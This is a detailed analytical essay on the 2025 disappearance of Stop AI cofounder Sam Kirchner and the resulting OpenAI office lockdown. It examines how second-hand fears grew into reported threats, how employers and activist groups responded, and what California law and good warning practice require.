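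Other people also waited until Friday or later. The essay *You can't trust violence* is by an AI safety advocate who phoned AI companies' security teams about Kirchner when he disappeared. His disappearance was a reasonable trigger for both the advocate and the group, because the case for waiting had depended on being able to reach him. Stop AI could have prepared on Monday by agreeing what would prompt a warning and collecting the security teams' phone numbers.

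### What the group knew on each day

On Sunday, Hall knew that Kirchner was upset, wanted money and, by Hall's account, had turned violent when he didn't get it. Hall was right to refuse the money and to go to hospital. Nobody has said what Kirchner did for the rest of that night or whether anyone was with him.

The members had more to act on that Monday than on any other day, because they now knew of both the alleged assault and the remark about nonviolence. They spoke to Kirchner and called the police, which is more than many groups of friends would have done. But their follow-up was weak. The call produced nothing, and no account describes a second one before Friday.

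From Tuesday to Thursday, it was reasonable for the members to think the danger was falling, because Kirchner had apologized, he was still in contact, and they had seen no sign of a weapon. But they also knew that he had a hearing on Friday and was losing the group he had built. With little effort, they could have called the Oakland police, spoken to his lawyer and found someone to go with him to court, though nobody can say whether any of this would have kept him from leaving.

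### A procedure for a small group

1. Separate the two people, get medical care for anyone hurt, and ask someone to stay with each of them overnight. Call 911 if there is a weapon, a plan or a named target.
2. Write down that night what each witness saw and heard, with times and exact words, and change the passwords to the group's money and social media accounts.
3. Ask the injured person whether they want to report the assault or seek a restraining order, and offer to go with them.
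4. Suspend the other person within a day, in writing, with a date for the final decision.
5. Choose one contact who took no part in the quarrel, and tell the suspended person what the contact will not keep secret.
6. If anyone fears further violence, call the police both where the person lives and where a likely target is. Ask whether a gun violence restraining order is possible, and call again if nobody responds.
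7. Agree on what will trigger a warning to possible targets, such as an attempt to get a weapon, a named victim or a sudden disappearance, and decide who will make the calls.
8. Arrange company for any stressful date already on the calendar, and keep the contact in place for several weeks if the decision is to expel.

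## Warning the police and the company, and locking down the offices

Stop AI's members were last in touch with Kirchner on the evening of Thursday 20 November 2025. By the next afternoon he was missing, his name had gone out over police radio, and OpenAI had told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors. In between, several people passed on warnings about him that did not all describe the same danger.

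### Friday 21 November

Shortly before 4 a.m., Kirchner posted on X that he was no longer part of Stop AI. Nobody has reported a later message from him. Kaufmyn and Reichstadter went ahead with the 8 a.m. press conference outside the courthouse. When Kirchner failed to appear at the hearing that followed, Judge Evangelista issued the bench warrant.

The hearing also dealt with Altman's subpoena, which his lawyers wanted thrown out. KQED reported that Evangelista left that decision to whichever judge would preside over the trial. Members of Stop AI later said they had lost the subpoena because Kirchner missed the hearing, according to the SFGATE report that Briefly excerpted. KQED's account offers little support for that claim, since the question was still open when the hearing ended.

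That same morning, Hall went to check on Kirchner at his apartment in West Oakland. KALW reported that he found the door ajar and Kirchner's phone and laptop on the bed, and that the bike and camping gear were gone. Kirchner may have left his phone behind to avoid being found. The missing camping gear suggests he planned to live outdoors for a while, which would be an odd way to prepare for attacking an office that day, though he could have had both in mind. Nothing Hall described finding pointed to a weapon. No report gives the time of his visit, so it is unclear whether he went before somebody called 911.

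That call came just before 11 a.m., according to WIRED, citing Citizen, an app that publishes information from emergency calls and police radio. The caller reported that a man was making threats and intended to harm people at 550 Terry Francois Boulevard, near OpenAI's offices in Mission Bay. In a radio recording archived on the app, a speaker named the man and said he might have bought weapons and meant to target other OpenAI sites too.

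That afternoon, at least an hour after the call, OpenAI told its staff to stay inside. The company may have spent that time checking the information, or the warning may have taken that long to arrive. No report gives the time the lockdown ended. By the next day, neither OpenAI nor the police had issued a full statement or confirmed an arrest, according to Hoodline's *Alleged Threat Sends OpenAI's Mission Bay HQ Into Lockdown* (2025).

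### Who warned whom

Stop AI's members had already phoned the San Francisco police on Monday, without result. Morgan describes a call that a member made out of caution, apparently after Kirchner vanished, warning that Kirchner could be a danger to people working at AI labs. She writes that this call led to the lockdown. Stop AI also said it had taken steps to notify security at the major American companies developing superintelligence, but it did not name the companies or say when it reached them.

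The AI safety advocate who wrote *You can't trust violence* also phoned AI companies' security teams. The advocate wrote that Kirchner had indicated possible violent intentions towards OpenAI before he disappeared. That goes further than Stop AI's own statement, and the essay doesn't explain how its author knew.

The police then warned their own officers in a bulletin based on information from two people who had called the department that day, according to the San Francisco Standard, a local news site. Nobody has publicly identified either caller. One may have been the Stop AI member whom Morgan describes, and one may have made the 911 call recorded by Citizen.

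OpenAI could therefore have heard about Kirchner from the police, Stop AI and the advocate within a few hours. If all three warnings were based on what Hall had seen and heard on Sunday and Monday, they came from a single witness, even though three warnings sound much more convincing than one. A security team can check for this by asking each caller how they know and who told them. It isn't known whether OpenAI's team did so.

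### The versions of the threat

| Account | What Kirchner allegedly said or intended | Weapon | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop AI's statement, 22 November | Renounced nonviolence; the group was "unaware of any specific threat" | Hall feared he might get one | Members' own dealings with him |
| Hall, speaking to The Atlantic | No direct threats, as far as Hall knew | No known weapon | His own conversations with Kirchner |
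| 911 call, in Citizen's data | Was making threats and intended to harm people at an address near OpenAI | None mentioned | An unidentified caller |
| Police radio, 21 November | Intended to target other OpenAI sites | May have bought weapons | None given |
| OpenAI's internal message, 21 November | "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees" | None mentioned | "Our information" |
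| Police bulletin, reported by the San Francisco Standard | Threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people" | Threatened to buy high-powered weapons | Two callers |
| Wall Street Journal, July 2026, as quoted by Slashdot | Had led sit-ins at OpenAI; the quoted passage describes no threat | None mentioned | None given |

The accounts differ most about the weapon. Hall was afraid that Kirchner might get one. According to the bulletin, the callers said he had threatened to buy some, while the account on the radio was that he might already have bought them. The difference matters because the police can try to prevent a purchase, but after one they may be looking for an armed man. Techdirt, citing the Standard's coverage, reports that by early December the police were warning that he could be armed and dangerous. No report describes a gun shop, a receipt or anyone who saw a weapon.

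The Standard's headline, which Techdirt also quotes, described a "'volatile' activist whose death threats shut down OpenAI office". "Volatile" was Stop AI's word for his behaviour. The reports of death threats came from the callers, and Stop AI had said it knew of none. The headline combined the two accounts without mentioning that they disagreed about the threats.

The Journal's passage begins with "an intense 27-year-old activist" and moves on to people who would stop AI "by any means necessary". Its examples are an unknown attacker who fired 13 shots at an Indianapolis councilman's home and the student accused of attacking Altman's home. A reader could easily group Kirchner with them, although nobody has reported that he attacked a stranger.

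### How a fear can become a threat

From the alleged assault and the remark about nonviolence, Hall inferred that Kirchner might get a weapon and use it on people who work at AI companies. Both inferences were reasonable, but Kirchner had not told him either of these things. People who hear a story second-hand usually remember the conclusion better than the steps that led to it, so Hall's fear that Kirchner would shoot someone at OpenAI could easily be retold as a threat Kirchner had made.

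More of the uncertainty can get lost in an emergency call. A dispatcher needs to know quickly what is happening and where, and usually has to choose a call type from a fixed list. A worried friend who doesn't know where a missing man is can give only the address of the people he might hurt. On a public app, the call may then look like a report of a man making threats there. Nobody has shown that this happened on 21 November, but it would explain why the earliest record gives a street address for a man whose friends did not know where he was.

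WIRED wrote that Kirchner allegedly intended to harm people *at* 550 Terry Francois Boulevard. Munene's *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Office After Activist Threat Raises Alarm* and Hoodline said instead that he was allegedly making threats *near* it, a small change in wording that placed him in the area. No report describes anyone seeing him in Mission Bay that day.

Psychologists have found this kind of drift in experiments. In 2015, Mehdi Moussaïd, Henry Brighton and Wolfgang Gaissmaier had people pass information about the benefits and risks of triclosan, an antibacterial chemical, along chains of ten. The messages became shorter and less accurate, and people changed them to fit what they already believed. In 2018, Robert Jagiello and Thomas Hills found that messages about nuclear power, a dreaded subject, became more negative as they moved along a chain. Showing people the original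 balanced information again near the end did little to reverse this. Neither experiment involved a missing person or a real emergency. In those situations, dispatchers can question the caller, but both have less time to be careful.

The drift continued in the press after the lockdown:

- Munene wrote that OpenAI's alert had identified a "credible threat". The messages that WIRED quoted do not contain that phrase.
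- Futurism reported that Kirchner had allegedly threatened to "shoot and kill" OpenAI employees and was "on the run and hiding from police". He had left his phone and laptop behind, so he may not have known that the police were looking for him over the alleged threats.
- Gazetteer SF wrote that he vanished after the police warned about him, and dated this to December. He had in fact vanished by the morning of 21 November, and the reported police warnings followed.
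- RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) put the remark about nonviolence before the alleged assault, which makes the assault look like the first step of a plan. Hall told The Atlantic that he heard the remark the next morning.

Copying also made the evidence look broader than it was. Hoodline's article, which is labeled as AI-assisted, credited the 911 call to Analytics Insight, the site that published Munene's article, and the internal messages to WIRED, as if there were two sources. WIRED had already reported the call, the radio traffic and the messages, and the quoted part of Munene's article adds no new witness to any of them.

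It is also possible that the callers were right, and that Kirchner told them things he kept from Stop AI's members. The bulletin's account includes several offices, high-powered weapons and the words "murder people", none of which appear in anything Hall is known to have said. A caller who had heard a real threat would likely report such specific details.

However, the callers' story has the same outline as Hall's fear, with a weapon and AI workers as the victims. It also reached the police on the day when worried people were spreading that fear as widely as they could. It seems somewhat more likely that Hall's fear had come to be repeated as a threat than that the cofounder had made a threat none of his close colleagues had heard about. The evidence is too thin for much confidence, and anyone handling the warning that morning was right to allow for both possibilities.

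If the police kept the call recording, it would probably settle much of this by showing whether the callers claimed to have heard Kirchner themselves. The lack of charges doesn't settle it, because to convict someone of making a criminal threat, California prosecutors must prove, among other things, that the speaker meant the words to be taken as a threat and that the words put the victim in sustained fear. Violent talk to a friend might not meet that test even if the friend reported it accurately.

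### What OpenAI told its staff

OpenAI's internal communications team posted the first known message on Slack, the company's chat system. The team named Kirchner, mentioned his link to Stop AI, and warned that he had been at the San Francisco offices before. He had been there as a protester. Staff received three photographs of him and, according to Hoodline, a request to contact security if they saw him.

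Staff were told to stay inside, and anyone who left was to take off their badge and avoid clothes with the OpenAI logo. Both precautions make sense against an attacker who wants to hurt the company's employees but doesn't know them by sight, because they make employees harder to identify on the street. People could still go home, so Goldman's term for the instruction, "shelter in place", is perhaps better than "lockdown".

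Later a senior member of the company's global security team wrote that there was "no indication of active threat activity". The team was still assessing the situation and taking "measured precautions" in the meantime. This message was useful because employees had just received a man's photograph and could otherwise have taken the precautions as a sign that he was on his way.

The first message was weaker because OpenAI wrote "Our information indicates" without saying who supplied the information or when Kirchner was supposed to have expressed his interest in harming people. OpenAI may have wanted to protect a caller, which would be a good reason to leave out a name, but it could still have written that the information was second-hand and unconfirmed.

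OpenAI gave WIRED no statement before publication and did not answer KQED's questions two weeks later. This silence makes it less likely that the company exaggerated the danger to discredit protesters, as its critics might suspect, since a company looking for publicity would have talked to reporters. But because it stayed silent, OpenAI also never corrected the reports that overstated its alert as a "credible threat".

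### Why a company may act before it is sure

A company that waits to confirm a threat before locking down its offices may be attacked first. Keeping people indoors for an afternoon is a comparatively small disruption, and the company can end it at any time.

Suppose 1,000 employees each lose an hour of work worth $150, for a total of $150,000. Suppose also that if an attacker really came, the lockdown would prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at roughly $13 million when it decides which safety measures are worth their cost. The lockdown then pays for itself if the chance of an attack is above

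$150,000 ÷ $13,000,000 ≈ 0.012, or about 1.2%.

A company following this rule could lock down 80 times for every real attack and still be acting sensibly. If each employee lost four hours, the threshold would rise to about 4.6%. The inputs are guesses, but the threshold stays low unless a lockdown offers almost no protection. A lockdown could do harm if the attacker were already in the building, so guards need to check the doors before telling everyone to stay put.

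The sum leaves out fear, which is a large part of the harm a false alarm does. Employees spent that afternoon wondering whether a man in a photograph wanted to kill them, and some of them had to walk home past the place where he used to protest. People also learn to ignore alarms after repeated false ones. A 2009 paper by Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false. One lockdown is unlikely to have that effect, but locking down over every angry post might.

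Kirchner had the most to lose if the alarm was false, but the company's calculation leaves him out. The company shared his name and picture with a large workforce on an internal system, and someone leaked material from it within hours. WIRED withheld his name, but Stop AI published it the next day. Even if he never made a threat, he may find it hard to get a job or rejoin his friends. A frightened person who learns that the police think he is armed also has another reason to stay away.

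Inaccurate information about a weapon can also get someone killed. In a study published in 2020, the criminologist Paul Taylor put 306 police officers through a simulated call about a possible trespasser, who pulled a phone from his pocket. About six in ten officers shot the man when the dispatcher had said he seemed to be holding a gun, compared with fewer than three in ten when the dispatcher had mentioned no object. A caller who turns "I'm afraid he'll buy a gun" into "he may have bought a gun" could endanger the missing person as well as alarm the people he might hurt.

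None of this means that OpenAI should have kept its offices open, but a company can restrict access without naming anyone or circulating a photograph. Guards and receptionists need the photograph most, because they decide who comes in. Sending it to everyone was defensible here, since staff might have met him outside any of several offices, but the company needed to say clearly how little it knew and, later, to tell staff how the matter had ended.

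### What California expects of employers

Since July 2024, section 6401.9 of California's Labor Code has required most employers to keep a written workplace violence prevention plan. The plan must explain how employees can report a threat without reprisal, how the employer will investigate, how it will alert staff to the location and nature of an emergency, and how staff are to evacuate or take shelter. Employers must also train staff on the plan and keep a log of violent incidents, without details that would identify the people involved. Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, enforces these rules.

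The law's definition of a threat covers online posts and conduct as well as spoken words. It includes behaviour that people perceive as conveying an intent to cause physical harm, even if the person had no such intent. An employer therefore can't ignore a report just because the words were ambiguous, but the law doesn't require a lockdown every time someone reports a concern. It is unclear whether the log would have to include a threat allegedly made elsewhere, because the definition of workplace violence refers to threats that occur at a place of employment. OpenAI's messages broadly match the duty to alert staff, but its plan is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company followed it.

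An employer can also ask a court for a workplace violence restraining order under section 527.8 of the Code of Civil Procedure. The employer applies on behalf of an employee who has suffered violence, a credible threat of violence or, since January 2025, harassment. The law defines a credible threat as a knowing and wilful statement or course of conduct that would make a reasonable person fear for their safety and that serves no legitimate purpose. A judge can grant a temporary order within about a day and then holds a hearing, usually within three weeks, where the employer needs clear and convincing evidence. The final order can last up to three years and bars the restrained person from having guns.

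No report says that OpenAI sought such an order against Kirchner, and getting one would have been difficult. Judges may consider second-hand statements at these hearings, but a message that began "our information indicates" would be weak evidence unless a caller came forward to support it. Someone would also have had to hand Kirchner the papers before the hearing, and nobody could find him. An order might still have been worth seeking if OpenAI had a witness, because the gun ban would have addressed the danger that worried people most. The order could not have forbidden lawful protest.

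After an earlier arrest, a judge had barred Reichstadter from OpenAI's premises. On 4 December, less than two weeks after the lockdown, he allegedly went back to protest at the headquarters anyway, and KQED found that he was still in jail without bond the next day. The order didn't keep him away, but it gave the police grounds to arrest him without waiting for him to do anything worse. This depended on him turning up in public, as he always did, and the order would have been much less useful against someone in hiding.

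Fast Company's *AI anxiety is turning volatile* reports that the man accused of attacking Altman's home in April 2026 then went to OpenAI's headquarters. Guards there dealt with him in person, but in November 2025 the company's managers had to act on other people's accounts of a man nobody could find.

### What a useful warning contains

The US Department of Homeland Security asks people who report suspicious activity to describe who or what they saw, when and where, and why it seemed suspicious. That is a good start for a bystander, but someone reporting a friend also has to separate what they know from what they fear, because listeners will probably mistake their fears for inside knowledge. A caller can read the following aloud in about a minute, and can send the same text to the police and every company to keep the reports consistent.

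- **What someone saw or heard, in the exact words if possible.** Here that meant the alleged assault, Kirchner's reported remark about nonviolence word for word, and what Hall found at the apartment.
- **Who saw or heard it.** A caller who got the story from Hall should start with "Hall told me". The person taking the call can then phone Hall, and won't count two callers as two witnesses.
- **When it happened.** The alleged assault was on Sunday, the remark on Monday and the last contact on Thursday evening. Without those dates, a listener may think that everything happened on Friday morning.
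- **What the caller only fears.** "I'm afraid he may get a weapon and hurt people at an AI company. I don't know that he has one, and I haven't heard him name a person or a place." The caller should mention the risk that he may harm himself too, because officers who expect only an attacker may approach him in a way that makes things worse.
- **Whom to call back.** The caller should leave a name and number, along with those of the first-hand witness and someone Kirchner trusts who could talk to him if the police find him. The caller should also write down whom they have warned, so that they can phone every one of them again if he turns up safe or the story proves wrong.

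## Disavowing a founder and changing the group afterwards

On Saturday 22 November 2025, the day after the lockdown, Stop AI published a statement on X that named Kirchner, accused him of assault and announced that the group had expelled him. WIRED had not named him in its report, so many people first learned his identity from Stop AI. The statement's readers would include volunteers, reporters, frightened employees and possibly Kirchner himself, and wording that comforted some of them could alarm others.

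### The statement of 22 November

Stop AI opened its statement by saying it was committed to nonviolence and to a permanent ban on superintelligence. It wrote that Kirchner had "betrayed our core values" by assaulting a member who refused him access to funds, and that the victim feared he might get a weapon and use it on people at AI companies. The group said it had kept him from the money, told the police about its concerns and expelled him. It disavowed his actions "in the strongest possible terms" and said it wished no harm on anyone, including the people developing superintelligence.

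Stop AI was more candid than it needed to be in some of this. It admitted that members had been in touch with Kirchner until Thursday evening, had not thought him an immediate threat and now had no idea where he was. A group worried only about its image would have left that out, because readers could ask why members had waited until Friday to warn the companies. Stop AI also wrote that he might be a danger to himself, which told readers he might need help.

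The group was less open about Kirchner's rank. It called him "one of our members", although he had cofounded Stop AI and had been one of its two best-known figures for more than a year. Ellen, its adviser, called him "an early activist" in a post that Morgan quotes. Neither phrase is false, but both make him sound marginal, and City Journal and Techdirt soon reported that he was a cofounder. When a group plays down someone's position, people have a reason to doubt the rest of what it says.

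The statement also did not tell readers on 22 November that Hall, the accuser and alleged victim, led the organisation publishing it. Victims often have good reasons to stay anonymous, and Hall later told the story under his own name. But the group could have said that the alleged victim held a senior role without naming him.

Stop AI mentioned the refused funds in one sentence and the feared weapon in the next, but never said what Kirchner wanted the money for. City Journal and Transformer both combined the two into an attempt to buy a weapon, though Transformer is generally careful about the differences between these groups. Stop AI could probably have prevented both mistakes by adding, "We don't know what he wanted the money for."

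### Naming someone before any charge

There were good reasons to name Kirchner. People can't look for a missing man without knowing who he is, and an acquaintance he asked for a place to stay might not have heard the news. Stop AI had contacted the major companies, but it wrote that it also wanted to inform "any other potentially affected parties", which could include smaller firms it had not phoned. His name was also already partly public, because it was in a police radio recording available to anyone on the Citizen app.

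Still, far more people read a post on X than listen to archived police radio, and a post is hard to withdraw once people have copied it. Kirchner had not been able to answer the accusation. He, Kaufmyn and Reichstadter were also due to stand trial together within two weeks, and a prospective juror might now have read that one of the defendants could be dangerous. The defence lawyers had an obvious reason to want to see the text before it was posted, though it has not been reported whether they did.

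Stop AI described the assault as a fact. It had better grounds than an outsider because, by its own account, Kirchner had accepted responsibility when members met him. But readers could not check that, and "a member told us that Kirchner hit him" would have warned them just as well. In California, a false accusation of a crime can be defamatory, though truth is a complete defence. Attributing the claim doesn't remove that legal risk, but it tells readers where the information comes from.

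The group was probably right to name him that day, mainly because he was missing. If he had been at home and answering his phone, Stop AI could have given his name privately to the police and the companies, and announced, without naming him, that it had expelled a member for violence.

### The appeal to Kirchner and the slogan

Stop AI also wrote to Kirchner directly. Techdirt describes this appeal as a separate post, but a copy on the Effective Altruism Forum combines it with the statement. The group said it cared about him, asked him to let them know he was okay and wrote that, as far as it knew, "you haven't yet crossed a line you can't come back from". The text ended, "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win."

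One reader on the forum called that ending "really inappropriate", pointing out that hundreds of people had worried that day that the group's cofounder might hurt them, possibly with a weapon. The reader was unsure what Stop AI meant by the line Kirchner had not crossed, but thought he should never work on AI issues again either way. The reader also complained that the group did not seem to agree. Someone else replied that Stop AI had presumably meant only that he "hadn't actually harmed someone in real life yet".

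The reply can't be quite right, because the group had just accused him of harming Hall. The group must have meant something worse, such as killing somebody. On that reading, Stop AI was telling a man who might think he had ruined his life that he could still recover from hitting a colleague. That was worth saying, but "yet" was a bad choice of word, since an OpenAI employee could easily take it to mean that his friends expected him to go further.

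The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite gave a general argument for this kind of appeal in his 1989 book *Crime, Shame and Reintegration*. He favoured condemning the act while still treating the offender as someone who belongs, because he thought branding offenders as outcasts would push them towards others who approve of what they did. Stop AI largely took this approach, disavowing Kirchner's actions and then telling him that it cared about him.

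Braithwaite's idea has some experimental support. In Canberra in the late 1990s, researchers randomly assigned offenders to either court or a meeting with their victims and their own supporters. Lawrence Sherman, Heather Strang and Daniel Woods reported in 2000 that violent offenders under 30 who went to the meetings committed about 38 fewer offences a year per 100 people than those who went to court. Drink-drivers who went to the meetings offended slightly more. However, the young offenders sat in a room with people who knew them, whereas Kirchner may never have seen the post, because he had left his phone and laptop behind.

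Leaving someone a way back to his friends also doesn't require offering him a place in the campaign. Kirchner could come home, find a lawyer and answer the charges over the blockades without ever speaking for Stop AI again. The forum critic was right that he should not return to protesting outside AI companies while their staff had reason to fear him, though "has to be over" is a harsh thing to say about the rest of a 27-year-old's life. Stop AI's leaders have not separated welcoming him back as a friend from welcoming him back as a campaigner. At a press conference when her trial opened in 2026, Kaufmyn asked Kirchner to get in touch so that they could "go forward in unity and fight this together", as Gazetteer SF reported. She plainly spoke out of affection, but she was also inviting him back into the campaign.

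The slogan came straight after the words to Kirchner, so Stop AI may have meant it for him. Hall says Kirchner had despaired of the movement's progress, and a promise that the group would win peacefully might have given him a reason to wait. "NEVER pause" may also have been a dig at PauseAI. But an employee who had just hidden a company badge had no reason to work this out, and would have seen a group whose cofounder had allegedly turned violent promising victory over their employer.

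Stop AI could have left out the slogan and written a shorter notice for the people who were afraid, such as: "Sam Kirchner, a cofounder of Stop AI, is missing. A member says Sam hit him on Sunday and later told him he had given up on nonviolence. We don't know of any weapon or plan to hurt anyone, but we are worried enough to have told the police and several companies. If you see Sam, please call the police and tell them he may need help." A friend could have written the personal message separately.

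Despite its faults, the statement did the most important thing, which was to make Kirchner's disappearance public. City Journal, which is otherwise very hostile to Stop AI, credited the group with doing this and with alerting the police. It wrote that the conditions for producing a "righteous assassin" were nearly complete, and that only a circle of supporters who would look the other way was missing. City Journal went too far in writing that Stop AI had reported his "stated intentions", because the group said it knew of no specific threat. But the group deserves the credit, because going public damaged its reputation and exposed a friend, and many organisations in its position would have waited to see whether he came back.

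### What PauseAI US and John Sherman said

PauseAI US had a different task, because Kirchner was not a member and it had parted from him long before. It condemned violence and threats, then used most of its statement to explain how it differed from Stop AI. It also disclosed that it had worked with Kirchner on a demonstration outside OpenAI on 12 February 2024, before Stop AI existed, when he ran protests and social media accounts under the name No AGI. Critics would have found this connection anyway, so it was sensible for PauseAI US to mention it first.

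The statement also named Reichstadter as one of the two founders whom PauseAI's leadership had not allowed to chain themselves to OpenAI's doors. That was relevant to the history, but nobody had accused him of violence that week, and a hurried reader might have connected him with the threats. PauseAI US could have made its point about the split without naming him.

Sherman, who had interviewed Kirchner on his podcast, wrote to him publicly. According to Techdirt, he began, "Sam, do not do anything violent. Please," and added that violence in the name of AI safety "would fail miserably, with terrible consequences for the movement". Sherman was a good person to say this, because Kirchner knew him and had reason to think he took the danger from AI seriously. But no one had shown that Kirchner was planning an attack, and strangers could take the plea as confirmation of the threat.

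| | Stop AI | PauseAI US | Sherman, as quoted by Techdirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it refers to Kirchner | "One of our members" | A founder of Stop AI and former protest partner | "Sam" |
| Message to him | "We care about you", and a request for contact | None | A plea not to use violence |
| Main reason given against violence | The group's values, and wishing no harm on anyone | The group's values and the law | It would fail and hurt the movement |
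| Words about the cause | A ban on superintelligence; "We WILL win" | AI companies are "putting the entire world at risk" | The world needs to be "safer from AI risk" |

Nobody left the cause out entirely. PauseAI US repeated its accusation against the companies in a statement about threats to their employees, while explaining that its message was moral and not a threat. This was less jarring than a promise to win, but frightened employees didn't need to hear it that weekend either.

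The philosopher Émile Torres also denounced Kirchner's alleged acts, according to Transformer. Torres had been one of Stop AI's most prominent supporters, appearing on the first episode of its podcast and posting a photograph in one of its T-shirts. Earlier in 2025, Torres had warned that people in the effective altruism movement might start talking about using force against AI. The November scare instead involved a founder of Stop AI, which had often insulted effective altruists.

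### Deleting the recordings

Sherman took down both his interview with Kirchner and *Near Midnight in Suicide City*, a 90-minute documentary he had made with Stop AI and released in December 2024. The film had about 60,000 views. Weiss-Blatt kept copies of both. Goldman reports that Elmore, the head of PauseAI US, appears in the film holding a sign about humanity's chances against smarter-than-human AI. Its removal therefore also took down a public record of her appearance in a film about Stop AI, from which she was now distancing PauseAI US.

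No report gives Sherman's reasons, but decent ones are easy to imagine. He had used Kirchner's line about being willing to die for the cause to promote the interview, and leaving it up after the lockdown could have made a missing man look like a hero or brought abuse to his family. Sherman may also have had a less generous motive, because Transformer reports that in the week after the lockdown he launched a new organisation to warn the public about extinction.

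Even if Sherman meant well, deleting the recording left the public largely dependent on lines chosen by Weiss-Blatt, one of the movement's sharpest critics. Readers can't easily check what Kirchner said before and after those lines, or whether he talked about nonviolence elsewhere in the 74 minutes, which makes it harder to defend him as well as to criticise him.

The recordings might also have helped people who run groups like Stop AI. An organiser who watched the whole interview would see how ordinary a committed activist can look a year before his friends become afraid for him, which is hard to learn from a few alarming quotations.

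Sherman could have deleted the promotional clips and kept the full interview, with a note giving its date and what had happened since. If he thought even that would draw the wrong audience, he could have given the files to a university archive or shared them with researchers on request. News organisations often handle old interviews this way when a guest is later accused of something serious.

Techdirt found that Stop AI had also deleted a version of its proposal that would have required life in prison for anyone who broke its limit on AI training. The deletion may have had nothing to do with Kirchner, since the group had already changed its demands at least once.

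### Whether the case damaged the wider movement

Sherman had feared terrible consequences from an attack that did not happen. Activists also worried about how critics would interpret the lockdown. The Atlantic reported that Kirchner's disappearance soon set off anxious conversation about the whole AI safety movement. Transformer published a guide to the differences between the groups, and PauseAI supporters complained in the comments that it called all the groups anti-AI. On 28 November, Transformer clarified that not all of the groups oppose every form of AI.

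Critics used the case against people beyond Stop AI. Weiss-Blatt presented it as a warning about the rhetoric of everyone who predicts that AI will destroy humanity, most of whom had nothing to do with Stop AI. City Journal compared Kirchner with "extreme climate change obsessives" and blamed the broader fringes of the campaign against AI for giving his fears a moral rationale.

After the attack on Altman's home in April 2026, critics could present the case as the start of a pattern. Weiss-Blatt told Goldman that the warning signs had been there all along, "including the November 2025 lockdown", and asked how long the people spreading panic would avoid responsibility. In July, the Wall Street Journal included Kirchner in an article about activists preparing for a "war with AI". One Slashdot reader found it odd that such a war amounted to so little, and another blamed AI executives for issuing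 dire warnings about their own products.

There is less sign of practical damage. No report describes a company, court or legislature acting against PauseAI or another group because of Kirchner. When the San Francisco District Attorney announced Kaufmyn's conviction, she accused protesters of endangering public safety but did not mention Kirchner. Other organisations kept appearing with Stop AI. In March 2026, Stop AI joined a local protest called Stop the AI Race, and David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, spoke at Stop AI's press conference for the trial. A Quinnipiac poll cited by the Journal found that 55% of American adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Worry about AI was still respectable after the lockdown, though the people who worried did not necessarily approve of the protesters.

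A 2018 psychology study by Emile Bruneau, Nour Kteily and Emily Falk compared several ways of getting Americans to stop blaming Muslims in general for terrorist attacks by individual Muslims. The most effective was pointing out that people don't blame white Americans or Christians collectively when one of them commits a similar crime. Activists may therefore do better to ask critics for consistent standards than to keep condemning violence, although attitudes to a religion and to a protest movement may not change in the same way. Elmore was hoping for a simpler solution, telling Goldman that as people learn more about AI, they will see that "it's not so easy to paint [all of us] with one brush".

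### A more hopeful message

Soon after the lockdown, Hall told The Atlantic that Stop AI would stress that a different future was still possible, "rather than just trying to scare people, even if the truth is scary". The change had begun before Kirchner disappeared. Morgan dates it to Hall's election in October, and it was one cause of the quarrel between Hall and Kirchner. The alleged assault probably made the new approach easier to adopt, because its strongest opponent had gone.

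The group's events show the contrast most clearly. At a protest before the disappearance, KALW reported, members stood outside OpenAI dressed as robots and grim reapers, with scythes that read "Stop AI" in dripping blood. Kirchner shouted that anyone found guilty of trying to build superintelligence should face trial for attempting to murder everybody on Earth. For its last public event of 2025, the group held a "Vigil for Humanity" with lanterns at City Hall, away from any AI company. Someone still warned of extinction, but the speakers also prayed for the people who work at the companies and called their lives "sacred". This reassured employees more directly than the November statement did, though it came weeks later.

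Members also began to talk about problems other than extinction. Kaufmyn told Morgan that the group wanted to bring in people worried about autonomous weapons, surveillance, lost jobs and AI's use of resources. "We don't want the message to be all doom," she said. A broader message gives volunteers more winnable goals, since a city can restrict surveillance without a world treaty. It may also blur the demand for a total ban that made Stop AI distinctive, and someone who thinks extinction is near could see it as a distraction.

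Hall's boldest idea was a global general strike, in which workers in many industries stop work at the same time. He wanted it to happen before AI takes over so many jobs that refusing to work no longer puts pressure on anyone. The reasoning is sound, but such a strike would be very hard to organise. Around 100,000 people joined a general strike in 1946 in Oakland, where several of the group's members had lived, but the following year Congress outlawed many of the sympathy strikes that general strikes depend on. A group that drew about 20 members to the opening of its most important trial could not organise a general strike alone, and no report describes it making a serious start.

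The gentler tone has been inconsistent. Krueger, who isn't a member but whom Stop AI let speak at the press conference, said that the companies had "put a gun to all of our heads". Before her jail term, Kaufmyn urged technology leaders to "regain your humanity", which treats them as people with a conscience. She also said that she was not the one who should be in jail, according to ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), a report on an Israeli news site. That remark is much milder than calling for executives to stand trial for the attempted murder of eight billion people, but it still suggests that they belong in prison.

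### New leaders and no published new rules

By February 2026, Stop AI had a leadership council that included Kaufmyn, and by April it had five co-leaders. It's unclear whether the members voted for this arrangement or what happened to the post Hall had won in October. Goldman called Hall one of the group's leaders, so he seems to have kept his role but shared it.

Members of Extinction Rebellion were also mentoring the group. Their movement practises what it calls regenerative culture, which aims to build healthy relationships through mutual care. Kaufmyn said that Stop AI was strengthening itself internally so that it could reach more people. The mentoring may matter more than the change of slogans, since the core members had so little rest or distance in 2025, but nobody outside the group has described what it involves.

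No report describes a new written rule about violence, money or complaints against leaders. The closest thing is a post on X from 14 April 2026, four days after the attack on Altman's home, in which Stop AI said its current leadership was committed to nonviolence "in both actions and statements". In November 2025 it had spoken of "the principles and the practice of nonviolence". The newer wording explicitly covers speech, which is an improvement for a group whose cofounder had written about putting bullets through developers' heads. But it is still a promise by the people in charge, and it does not specify where members can complain if they think a leader has broken it.

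In the same post, the group claimed that it "has always adhered to nonviolent activism". That fairly describes its protests, but it is harder to accept as a description of everyone who led them, because Stop AI itself had accused one founder of assault.

### Reichstadter's removal and return

The April post also said that Stop AI had removed both founders in 2025. The group had already announced Kirchner's removal in November, but the public account of Reichstadter's removal was new. No published report explains why the group removed him.

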